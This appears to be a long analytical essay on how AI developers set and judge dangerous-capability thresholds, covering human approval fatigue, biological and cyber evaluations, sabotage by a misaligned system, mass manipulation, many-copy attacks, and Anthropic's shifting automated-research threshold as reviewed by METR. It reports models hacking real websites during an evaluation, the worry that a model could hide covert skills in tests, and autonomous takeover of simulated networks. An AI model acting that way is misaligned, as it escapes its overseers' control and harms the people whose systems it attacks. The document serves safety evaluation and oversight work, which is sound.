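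More frequent approval can therefore mean less supervision. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them harmful, and the user reads one in ten. The harmful request gets through 90% of the time. Now suppose the agent asks only about the ten actions that seem riskiest, and the user reads all ten and would recognise the harmful one. If those ten include the harmful action 80% of the time, it gets through 20% of the time. The second agent is permitted more autonomy but is safer. This depends on the agent selecting the right actions, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential.

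The objection shows that risk doesn't always rise with the level of autonomy, but it doesn't show that fully autonomous agents are safe. An inattentive user can still start paying attention and stop the agent, as Claude Code's experienced users do in about one turn in eleven. Mitchell and colleagues' strongest point is that people should keep the ability to say no, and approval fatigue is a reason to improve that ability. Feng and colleagues allow exceptions, such as an agent in a sealed simulation, or work so complicated that a person's interference would make the result worse.

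An evaluator who counts human approval as a safeguard could test it by planting requests that a careful person should refuse among ordinary ones, in a setting where they can do no damage. If users approve nine in ten of the planted requests, the agent is much closer to working unsupervised than you would expect from its settings.

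## Choosing the measure that will notice a given danger

An AI system that only answers questions has almost no autonomy, but it can still teach someone to do something dangerous. A threshold based on autonomy would miss that danger no matter how carefully the developer measured it. The right anchor depends on what stands between the system and the harm, and the person writing the threshold can find it in three steps:

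1. Write out the path from the system to the harm, and note who carries out each step.
2. Find the step that stops most attempts today. The obstacle is usually a shortage of expertise, labour or time, or a person in the loop who would refuse or raise the alarm.
3. Choose the anchor that measures whether the system removes that obstacle.

The obstacle to running a telephone scam is labour. Phone numbers and a plausible story are easy to get, but each caller can talk to only one victim at a time. A developer should therefore measure how many passable calls the system can make for a given sum, rather than how it compares with the world's best con artist.

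As with the linked tasks of a job, the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose two steps succeed 90% of the time and a third succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4%. A system that makes one of the easy steps certain raises the overall chance only to 4.5%, while one that raises the hard step from 5% to 50% raises it to about 40%. A system can therefore get a perfect score on a test of an easy step while the danger barely changes. Once a system removes one obstacle, another step becomes the hardest, so the developer has to repeat the exercise.

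The developer's own safeguards are also a step on the path, but capability tests should leave them out because safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in August 2026, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests.

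### Which anchor reveals which danger

In the table below, "early" means that the measure would change before the system makes the harm much more likely, and "late" means afterwards.

| Danger | What mostly stops it now | Human job | Tasks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons, made by people with basic training | Practical expertise | Late | Early | Not at all |
| New biological weapons, made by a well-funded team | Scarcity of leading specialists | Late | Early, if the tasks are hard enough for those specialists | Not at all |
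| Cyberattack | Skilled labour and time | Late | Early | Late |
| Sabotage by a misaligned system | Limited access, and people who would notice | Late | Early for tests of concealment, otherwise not at all | Early, if the level counts access |
| Mass manipulation | Labour, and access to an audience | Not at all | Late | Not at all |
| Many copies working at once | The number of skilled people | Late | Late, unless the test reports cost | Late |

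These marks are judgements. The evidence behind them is strongest for cyberattack and weakest for mass manipulation.

### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes physical laboratory work. A person does that work, reads the system's advice and decides what to do next, so the system can score near the bottom of every autonomy scale and still make the attack possible.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and neither mentions autonomy. The lower one is an uplift threshold, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage and use it.

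The higher threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic envisions a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and compares it with a fixed baseline, a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold is close to a role-based one, but it covers only the part of the specialist's job that is hard to hire for.

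Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of AI companies' safety documents, objects that this wording is narrower than before. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he accepts replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. If a model found a route that needed no such expert, a strict reader might conclude that the model hadn't replaced anyone.

Developers mostly test for the lower threshold with written questions that experts have also answered. The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The full test has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Human experts answered 21.1% of the remaining text-only questions correctly. A related test covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider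 likely weapons.

"Expert level" on such tests depends heavily on the questions. OpenAI used a different set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The average human score was 40%, nearly twice as high as on the other set, and every model OpenAI tested beat that average. But on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, all the models scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience.

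Written tests also no longer separate the most capable models from ordinary ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open model built for programming that scored no higher than other open models on the two pathogen tests but roughly matched the human experts. If expert-level answers were enough to make a weapon, anyone could already get them by downloading an open model.

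Two experiments from early 2026 tested whether such answers help beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with either AI models or only the internet. Those with AI scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 5.1% for the others, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, against 10.4%. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

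The other experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), put novices in a real laboratory. Its main measure was whether they completed three linked tasks: growing cells, molecular cloning and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The disagreement arises partly because the experiments measured different things. The computer problems tested whether people could work out what to do, while the laboratory trial also required them to do it by hand, three times in a row, without spoiling anything. If most beginners fail because they lack manual skill, better advice can triple their test scores but barely change how many finish the laboratory trial.

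The rest may be due to chance, because so few people finished. In the laboratory trial, people with AI did somewhat better at four of the five separate tasks. They were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If that were AI's only effect, the share completing all three tasks would rise from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one extra person in 77. The trial couldn't have detected this. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on success ranges from a cut of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling.

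The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help, and it can't show what the far stronger models of late 2026 would do. A developer could use the written tests as an early warning and laboratory trials to check whether manual skill is still an obstacle. But the trials are slow, and by the time this one appeared in February 2026, the models it tested were more than half a year old.

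Anthropic's higher threshold concerns well-funded teams and world-leading specialists, so neither a test of novices nor a comparison with the average virologist suits it. A better test would give recent PhDs a harmless design problem of similar difficulty, with and without the model, and have leading specialists judge the results without knowing which ones used the model.

### Cyberattack

Attacking a computer network requires skilled people who can work for hours or days. An AI system can provide this labour as well as advice, since the whole attack happens on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on cyberattack tasks since 2023, grading each task by the skill it requires: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. In each task the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". The grades apply to individual tasks, and AISI doesn't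 test whether a model could hold an apprentice's job.

Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert cyber task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Because each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation, AISI also built ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to link many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

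Models began to show the separate expert skills about a year before any model carried out a whole simulated attack by itself, so the table marks tasks as early and autonomy as late. A criminal who knew how to link the steps could have used those skills during that year.

Models probably also gained the dangerous skill before they could replace a security worker, though AISI's tests don't measure replacement directly. A professional who tests a company's defences agrees with the client on what to attack, avoids damaging live systems and explains the findings afterwards. The ranges require none of this, and they don't penalise models for setting off alarms. The nearest published figure is for a different job. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for the company's own researchers. Yet AISI concluded that the model could at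 least attack small, weakly defended company networks unaided once someone had given it a way in. Criminals don't need the rest of a security professional's job, so a threshold of "can replace a security professional" would probably have missed this danger in April.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that its time horizon for cyber tasks, the length of task that AI models could complete, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

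AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because models otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes sense for comparing models over time, but it would be a mistake in a threshold test, since an attacker can use more tokens. On the ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and expected models to do even better with more.

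A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. That increase could be due to chance, but the later version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Developers who test only at each release could miss improvements like these.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI reported that both models solved it in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, experimented and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before.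 AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its top level for cyber capability.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Turning the safeguards off was right for measuring capability. The lack of defenders matters more, because a real company might have noticed and stopped the attack.

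Zero Energy also shows that a pass rate can give little warning. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the success rate jumped straight from 0% to 100%. Counting completed steps gives more warning. On "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average, which was reason to expect that a later model would finish. A developer whose threshold is full network takeover could set an early-warning threshold at a smaller number of completed steps.

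### Sabotage by a misaligned system

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. If such a system worked inside an AI company, it could secretly weaken safety research or tamper with the training of its successors. Limits on what the system can access prevent this today, as does the likelihood that people would notice. A measure of skill alone doesn't account for either obstacle.

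Anthropic's threshold for this danger requires that people rely heavily on the system, that it have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that it have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

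Reliance and access describe how people use the system, so they belong with permitted autonomy. The capacity for independent action and subterfuge is closer to able autonomy. Anthropic combines the two, which avoids the main weakness of each. A very capable model can't sabotage much if it can read only public web pages, and a simple script can't plan sabotage even if it has access to everything. The same model can be above the threshold in one company and below it in another, because reliance and access differ between companies.

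The combination also means a company can cross the threshold without a new model. Suppose an agent spends a year suggesting code that engineers check, and then the engineers let it approve changes to the software that trains the next model. Its skill is the same, but the company relies on it more and gives it more access, so someone has to review the agent's permissions whenever they change. Restricting access can also bring a system back below the threshold, which would be impossible if the threshold depended only on skill.

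The threshold doesn't require evidence that the system has harmful goals. Anthropic asks what the system could do if someone or something directed it towards sabotage, deliberately or by accident. That is sensible for a warning, since evidence about a system's goals is less reliable than evidence about its permissions. But the threshold doesn't put numbers on "highly relied on", "extensive" or "moderate", so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether its agents had crossed it. Naming specific permissions, such as being able to change training code without human review, would help.

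Task tests can still measure subterfuge. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, partly because they do badly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now but warns that a model skilled at hiding things might hide that skill in a test. Anthropic concedes that if its models do have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims about sabotage fail too.

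It also isn't safe to assume that people would notice sabotage. Mowshowitz reports that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents are direct evidence that a developer can miss what its models do, though they don't show that a model was trying to sabotage anything. A developer could regularly plant harmless sabotage and record how much of it staff and monitoring software catch.

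Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's analysis covers only intentional harm, not careless mistakes. An agent that corrupts a training run through sloppy work may do as much damage as one that does it on purpose. Measuring how much people rely on an agent and what it can access would still reveal that danger, but a test of subterfuge would not.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because permissions and monitoring records are internal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers can vouch for a threshold that depends on access only to the extent that they can see who and what has that access.

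### Mass manipulation

Persuading millions of people usually takes a large staff and a way to reach them. An AI system can do the staff's work, and if millions of people already talk to it every day, it can reach them too. Measuring capability by human jobs, by tasks or by autonomy doesn't capture this combination well.

Comparison with a human job is a poor measure of the danger from political persuasion. A system might be a worse speechwriter than any professional and still be dangerous, because it can hold a private conversation with every voter and no professional can. Autonomy levels also miss this danger, as they do in biology, because a political operator can choose the message and approve every template, so the system counts only as a tool.

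Task tests look more promising, since researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. But effects far too small for such a test to detect can still matter. If a system talks to ten million people and changes the vote of one in a thousand, it changes 10,000 votes, which can decide a close election. To detect a change of size d in a share p, with an 80% chance of success and the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

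n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

people in each group. With p at one half and d at 0.001, n is about 3.9 million. A trial with a few thousand participants can therefore show that a system is very persuasive, but it can't rule out an effect large enough to change an election. Repeated conversations over months might have a larger effect than a single one, and ethical limits prevent researchers from testing the most harmful kinds of manipulation on real people.

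A developer could instead set a threshold on reach, such as how many people regularly discuss politics with the system, and then watch for signs that someone is steering its answers. This would track how far the system has removed the difficulty of reaching many people, and the developer already has the data. It wouldn't measure how persuasive the system is.

### Many copies at once

Measures based on human jobs, tasks or autonomy all describe one copy of a system at work. But once a developer has trained a model, anyone with access to it and enough computing power can run many copies at once, so the danger also depends on how many copies they can run.

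If one copy succeeds with probability p and the copies' failures are independent, the chance that at least one of N copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In April, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 30% of attempts, a rate that would look unreliable in an employee. But ten copies attacking ten identical networks would break into at least one 97% of the time. They would also cost far less than ten professionals working for 20 hours each, if computing power is cheap enough.

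Measuring cost can reveal differences between models with the same success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but Constantin reports that the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 attacks with the older model and about 59 with the newer one, roughly two and a half times as many.

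In research, the effect of extra copies is easier to overstate. Kwa's formula for research speed raises labour to the power 0.55, which implies that a hundredfold increase in labour would make research about 12.6 times as fast if the number of chips available for experiments stayed the same. Nobody has checked the formula that far outside ordinary conditions, and the copies would use up some of the chips. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may check one another's work less well than a hundred people would. Even so, a twelvefold speed-up would be far larger than the gain from one additional junior researcher.

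A threshold can allow for this by stating a budget. A developer can ask how much work of a given quality a system can do in a week for $100,000, rather than whether it matches one worker. Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly does this by comparing models with the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

### Is AI research an early proxy for other sciences?

Some dangers come from research in fields such as energy, robotics or weapons moving faster than governments can respond. Testing whether AI can automate research in each of these fields would be a huge job, so Anthropic tests only AI research and calls it an "early proxy" for the rest. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was low.

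In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR (2026) found the proxy claim likely to be correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, but was uncertain whether that was enough to consider the wider risk low. It suggested comparing AI systems with human experts in several sciences, running uplift trials, and consulting scientists who had tried to automate their own work. METR didn't investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

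The inference works only if no other dangerous field is automated before AI research. There are decent reasons to expect AI research to be automated early: it happens on computers, many of its experiments produce a score, and the companies that build the models use them for this work every day. Anthropic adds that AI research is easier to assess than other fields, and that automating it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Sciences that depend on physical experiments should generally take longer to automate. The biology trials are consistent with this, since AI improved novices' answers far more than their laboratory results.

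AI can transform a science without automating all of it. AlphaFold was already superhuman at its one task when the best chatbots could barely help with AI research. Predicting protein shapes is only one step in biology, but if the automated step is the one holding a field back, the whole field speeds up. METR similarly argues that AI research might accelerate enormously if models ran every experiment, even if people still chose the direction. Showing that a model can't fully automate AI research therefore doesn't rule out a dramatic speed-up in chemistry.

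Cyberattack is a possible counterexample, but the evidence is weak either way. Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in April. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Those dates are too close together to show which ability came first, especially since METR didn't say when the models would have crossed the threshold. Breaking into a network also isn't the same as automating a field of research.

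The proxy seems reasonable for sciences that need laboratories, but much less so for work that computers can both do and check. Developers can also rely on it only as long as they can rule out automated AI research. After that, they have to test the other fields separately. AISI needed five months to build one cyber range, so developers that wait until that point to design those tests will probably start too late.

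## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed: automated AI research at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the company's threshold for automated AI research. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Its models improved a great deal in those nine months, but Anthropic also changed the definition of the threshold, so it was not judging the same thing both times. The case is unusually well documented because METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument and later spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data.

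### From self-replication to the whole research staff

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised stronger protection for any model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", defined as a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks in an appendix. The tasks covered basic abilities that a system would need to gather resources and survive in the outside world if nobody intervened. A model also crossed the threshold if it could reach that score after extra elicitation work costing less than 1% of its training. The policy measured dangerous autonomy by a list of tasks with a pass mark, so anyone with the list and the model could have checked the result.

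When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had already swapped the original tasks, which it called placeholders, for a new set. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the new set as a stronger assessment of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". In the same entry, it admits that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic concluded from the first year that its policies needed more flexibility.

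The 2024 policy introduced a human job as a measure. A model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic, or if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. A model could meet the first condition without meeting the second. A company could add the equivalent of a thousand entry-level researchers and still speed up its research only modestly, because they would have to wait for chips.

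In March 2025, Anthropic split the two conditions into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level job and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration. It said it did this to clarify which capabilities would require safeguards beyond its existing standard.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026. It gave up its unilateral promise to pause, explaining that the overall risk depends on every developer, not just one. The threshold had previously been based on the job of one beginner. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models cross it if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress also counts as crossing it.

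| In force from | What would cross the threshold | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Half marks on a list of tasks related to self-replication | Tasks, chosen to measure autonomy |
| October 2024 | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerating scaling | A human job, or a rate of progress |
| March 2025 | The same conditions, as two separate thresholds | A human job; a rate of progress |
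| 2026 | Replacing the entire research staff, or doubling the rate of AI progress | A whole workforce, or a rate of progress |

The February version of the acceleration condition referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress.

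For the threshold to be crossed under the current wording, in force since July 8, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, where "extended" means at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

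The timing of the change could look suspicious. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the entry-level threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic had removed that threshold, so a model that could do everything a junior researcher does would no longer cross a threshold on that basis alone. Anthropic's stated reasons concern the policy as a whole and don't mention this difficulty. The change is also defensible, since a doubling of AI progress is much closer to the danger than the loss of some junior posts. But the old threshold would have been crossed earlier, and Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

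Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November, when Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's statements to investors. Anthropic plans a separate framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Sixteen answers

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the entry-level threshold still applied. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had addressed them. The model had saturated Anthropic's task tests, so they couldn't show whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like", mainly a survey of 16 of its staff.

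The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest possible answer was "<50% chance". Anthropic followed up with the five people who first chose a higher answer. One of them never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no in its summary and reported that nobody thought the model had reached the threshold.

The survey's answer scale is a serious flaw. A respondent who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would have ticked the same box as one who thought the idea absurd. The result would still have been unanimous if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, which is an alarming chance of having crossed a threshold that triggers safeguards.

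Going back to the five respondents is easier to defend, because people misread questions, and Anthropic may have learned that the five had a weaker claim in mind. But if a developer checks only the alarming answers, the number of them can only fall. Readers should know the final tally and also that almost a third of the sample (5 of 16) initially gave an answer that would have counted against the company's conclusion.

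Even a unanimous no would have left a lot of doubt. If 15 randomly chosen people all say no, the share of the whole staff who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And the share of people who believe something isn't the probability that it is true. The 16 all worked for the company and used the same tools, so they could easily have made the same mistake.

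METR reviewed the argument when Anthropic reused it in its February risk report. It criticised the sample size, the coarse answers and the framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. It also objected that the argument did not account for a possible large speed-up before full automation. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion that the risk was very low.

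Yet METR agreed with the conclusion, because Opus 4.6 had been in use for some time by then, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. So Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but its report gave readers no good reason to think so. The same survey would probably have looked just as reassuring for a somewhat stronger model, and if the developer kept that model internal, there would be no public use to check the survey against.

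Critics outside METR had similar worries. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, criticizes an Anthropic system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for containing very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration, even though all its tests of AI research were near saturation and the typical heavy user claimed to be twice as productive. The discussion also includes doubts that the productivity figures were real. Both complaints can be right, because if the self-reports are worthless, a survey of that kind can't show whether the danger is near or far away.

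METR recommended a larger sample, finer answers and measures that would show acceleration earlier. By the summer, Anthropic had the last of these.

### "Less than two" and "roughly two"

In August, Anthropic had to assess the speed of its research instead of a job. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had by July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

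Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which could also describe a factor of 1.2.

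The policy counts only acceleration that plausibly comes from automation, so the cause of the speed-up mattered as well as its size. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key reason why the faster pace continued. Automation can therefore start to sustain a trend that began for other reasons, making it relevant to the threshold without any visible change in the curve.

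In its November 5 review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

METR published a broader assessment on the same day. Between August 12 and October 29, it had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

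The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

- METR's main estimate is that the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
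- With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4.

The last result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the threshold has been crossed. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how good its models were, which would make the baseline wrong and 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and 1.4 is too low. The published data aren't enough to tell which is right.

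It also matters whether the analysis includes models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise an unchanged trend. That account no longer fits once internal models are added, so even a careful outsider relying on public releases could have concluded that little had changed. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower, at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model.

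Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public cannot check that 80% because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up AI research, which is a fair concern. METR adds that much of what it saw could be read in more than one way. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than on its data. One reason to give that judgement some weight is that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports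 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### What a doubling amounts to

Anthropic's policy gives a numerical example of the doubled rate. If computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a company that makes that gain in one year is progressing at twice the normal rate. At r times the normal rate, the gain in a year is 9^r.

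| Rate compared with normal | Gain in one year | Time to make two normal years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9-fold | 24 months |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 22-fold | 17 months |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 65-fold | 12.6 months |
| 1.97 (from the private August report) | 76-fold | 12.2 months |
| 2.0 (the threshold) | 81-fold | 12 months |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 470-fold | 8.6 months |

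A developer that makes a 65-fold gain in a year would need only 19 more days to reach 81-fold, though the gap between the two figures looks large. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish a pace of 1.9 from a pace of 2. A pace of 1.4 is clearly slower, because the developer would need five extra months to reach the same gain.

The table assumes that the index rises by the same number of points whenever effective computing power doubles. If it doesn't, a line that gets twice as steep need not mean an 81-fold increase. A threshold on the rate of progress can't avoid this problem of unequal steps, because a rate depends on distances along the scale.

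The same example shows how much harder it is to double the pace of AI progress than to double researchers' productivity. AI help doesn't quickly produce more chips for training. If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement. Since 27 is 3³, they have to improve three times as fast as normal. When computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally, as they do here, algorithms must improve 2r − 1 times as fast as normal to make overall progress r times as fast.

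Researchers then have to speed up by even more, because they need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Tripling the pace of algorithms would take nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the requirement at four to nine times when the acceleration begins. It then rises as people use up the easy ideas faster, and Cotra guesses that it is now about ten times.

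If researchers became twice as productive, algorithms in this model would improve √2 (about 1.41) times as fast. The year's gain would be 3 × 3^1.41, or about 14-fold, rather than 81-fold. Before Anthropic clarified its wording in April, a reader could have taken either figure to be the threshold.

Under the model, METR's estimate also doesn't fit well with the evidence on productivity. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was that Anthropic's researchers got 2.5 times as much done, which made research about 1.7 times as fast. With computing power growing as usual, overall progress would be about 1.35 times normal. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration to 1.9 times normal, it has to bring progress to about 1.7 times normal by itself, which on Cotra's assumptions takes roughly a sixfold gain in labour.

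Anthropic's staff do report gains of that order. Cotra cites informal reports of about 12-fold gains from using internal models. But participants in METR's first productivity trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and some people have doubted much smaller claims by Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would be worth as much to the company as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely for the spring's Mythos model.

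Part of the gap may be due to timing, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and METR's assessment runs to October, so it covers stronger models. Counting code may also miss some of what AI contributes. Or AI may be responsible for less of the acceleration than METR believes. This last possibility would matter most for the threshold, though under the policy automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

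### Crossed, or about to be?

Anthropic disclosed its changing view in filings for its public share offering. In the original filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

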